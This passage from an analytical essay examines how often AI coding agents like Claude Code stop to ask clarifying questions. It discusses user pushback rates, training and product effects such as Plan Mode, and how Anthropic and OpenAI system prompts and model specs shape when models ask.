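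After an agent's turn had ended, users pushed back about 46% of the time by correcting it, rejecting its work or reporting a failure. That is about 15 times as often as Claude asked. The category also includes users who changed their minds, and a failure report may describe an ordinary bug, so pushback doesn't always mean that Claude should have asked a question. The labels are also rough, since the small model that assigned them agreed with human labels on whether the user was pushing back at all in 79 of 100 test prompts. Still, the amount of pushback suggests that users notice many of the agent's mistakes. That favours guessing first when a mistake is easy to undo, though only 59% of the code that agents produced in these sessions ended up in what developers committed.

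### What the rates can show about training

Anthropic says that it trains Claude to ask clarifying questions when a task is ambiguous, and it encourages other developers to do the same. If so, at least one developer is working against any pressure to guess that comes from raters or from rewards for finished tasks. But the study compares Claude's stops with its users' interruptions, not with the stops of a model trained differently. The 16.4% rate could therefore be the result of this training, or other training could have reduced it from a higher rate.

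Anthropic describes an agent's autonomy as the combined result of the model, the user and the product. Users choose the tasks, and in the later study they made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as which approach to take and what counts as done, while Claude made about 80% of the execution decisions. Claude has fewer questions to ask when a user arrives with a settled plan. The number of Claude Code users doubled between January and mid-February 2026, and such growth could change how often Claude asks even if the model stays the same.

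Claude Code's Plan Mode also gives Claude an occasion to ask, because Claude draws up a plan for the user to approve before it changes any files. Anthropic acknowledges that features like this might affect the figures. In SWE-chat, the step that ends Plan Mode made up 0.1% of tool calls but was the last call before 14.7% of user interruptions. Users evidently treat the plan as a chance to redirect the agent, so it serves some of the purpose of a clarifying question even when Claude has no doubts about the request.

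Baumann and colleagues found that the share of turns in which the agent stopped to ask stayed roughly stable from January to September 2026, although Anthropic released several new models in that period. The successive models may stop to ask at similar rates, or users and the product may influence the rate more than the model does. The analysis doesn't separate the models, so it can't rule out either explanation.

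The sessions behind the 16.4% are private, and the company that reports the figures also trains the model, uses it to label the data and sells the product. None of this is a reason to think the figures are wrong, but outsiders have to rely on smaller, less representative sources like SWE-chat.

Anthropic could test its claim directly by randomly assigning sessions to two versions of a model, one trained to ask and one not, with the same system prompt and tools. Detecting a difference between 16.4% and 15.4% would take about 21,000 turns per version, or somewhat more because turns by the same user resemble each other. A product with this many users would supply them quickly. Judging which of the extra questions were worth asking would be harder.

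### What developers tell their models about asking

A system prompt is text that a developer places before the conversation. The model takes it into account when producing each token, so the prompt can change how likely the model is to ask a question without changing its weights. In VagueBench, a prompt made a Qwen model ask more often, but the model was hardly better at choosing when to ask. Developers can just as easily use a prompt to make a model ask less often.

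Simon Willison's *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7* (2026) describes a new section on acting versus clarifying in the system prompt for Anthropic's chat apps. The section tells Claude that, when minor details are missing, people typically want it to "make a reasonable attempt now, not to be interviewed first". It tells Claude to ask at the start only if the request is "genuinely unanswerable without the missing information", for instance because it refers to an attachment that isn't there.

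The football request is answerable in this sense, so the instruction favours naming a player over asking which sport the user means. Claude could still answer and then ask, or cover both sports. The instruction may suit most users, but if the asking rate in the app is low, Anthropic may have chosen that rate because it holds a belief about users similar to the one that the usual explanation attributes to raters. Researchers who test a model outside the app normally write their own prompt, so they may measure a different rate for the same weights.

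Anthropic's prompting guide for Claude Fable 5 gives developers who build agents a sample instruction that tells the model to pause for the user only for destructive or irreversible actions, real changes of scope, and input that only the user can provide. In Claude Code, this instruction would probably keep most requests for credentials and some requests for approval, but eliminate many offers of a choice between approaches. By rough calculation, the rate of stopping to ask on the most complex goals would fall from 16.4% to 10.7% if it eliminated all of those offers, and to about 7.2% if Claude also ran its own diagnostics instead of asking the user for results.

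OpenAI publishes its intentions in the Model Spec, a document that describes how its models should behave. The wording on questions has shifted over time:

- In 2024, OpenAI's *introducing the model spec* listed "Ask clarifying questions when necessary" among the default behaviours.
- The February 2025 version, as listed by Zvi Mowshowitz in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, told models to state their assumptions as well, and to ask when appropriate.
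- In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) tells an assistant that takes actions to consider which of them depend on assumptions about the user's intent, and to ask as appropriate. Its example is a user who says "clean up my desktop" and loses all their files.

None of these versions sets a threshold, so "necessary" and "appropriate" leave the decision to the model and whoever trains it. OpenAI's *our approach to the model spec* is more specific about agents and says they should fill in missing details on their own while carefully controlling real-world side effects. By that standard, a coding agent that guesses at a file format and continues is behaving as intended, as long as the guess is easy to undo.

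The 2024 text also described a setting called "interactive", for which OpenAI was building support. According to DaoCloud's *Large Language Model Spec*, a copy of that text, the default was a chatty style with clarifying questions. With the setting off, the model was supposed to return only the requested content, which suits a program that can't reply to a question. The same model could therefore ask questions at very different rates depending on this setting.

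System prompts can also differ between models within one product. Product Compass' *Claude Fable 5 Prompting* describes an outsider's capture of the prompts that Claude Code sends. The prompt for Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 was about 70% shorter than the older one, while Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5 still received a full version of 2,094 words. Anthropic did not publish these figures. If they are right, a difference in how often Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 ask questions in Claude Code could be partly due to their different prompts.
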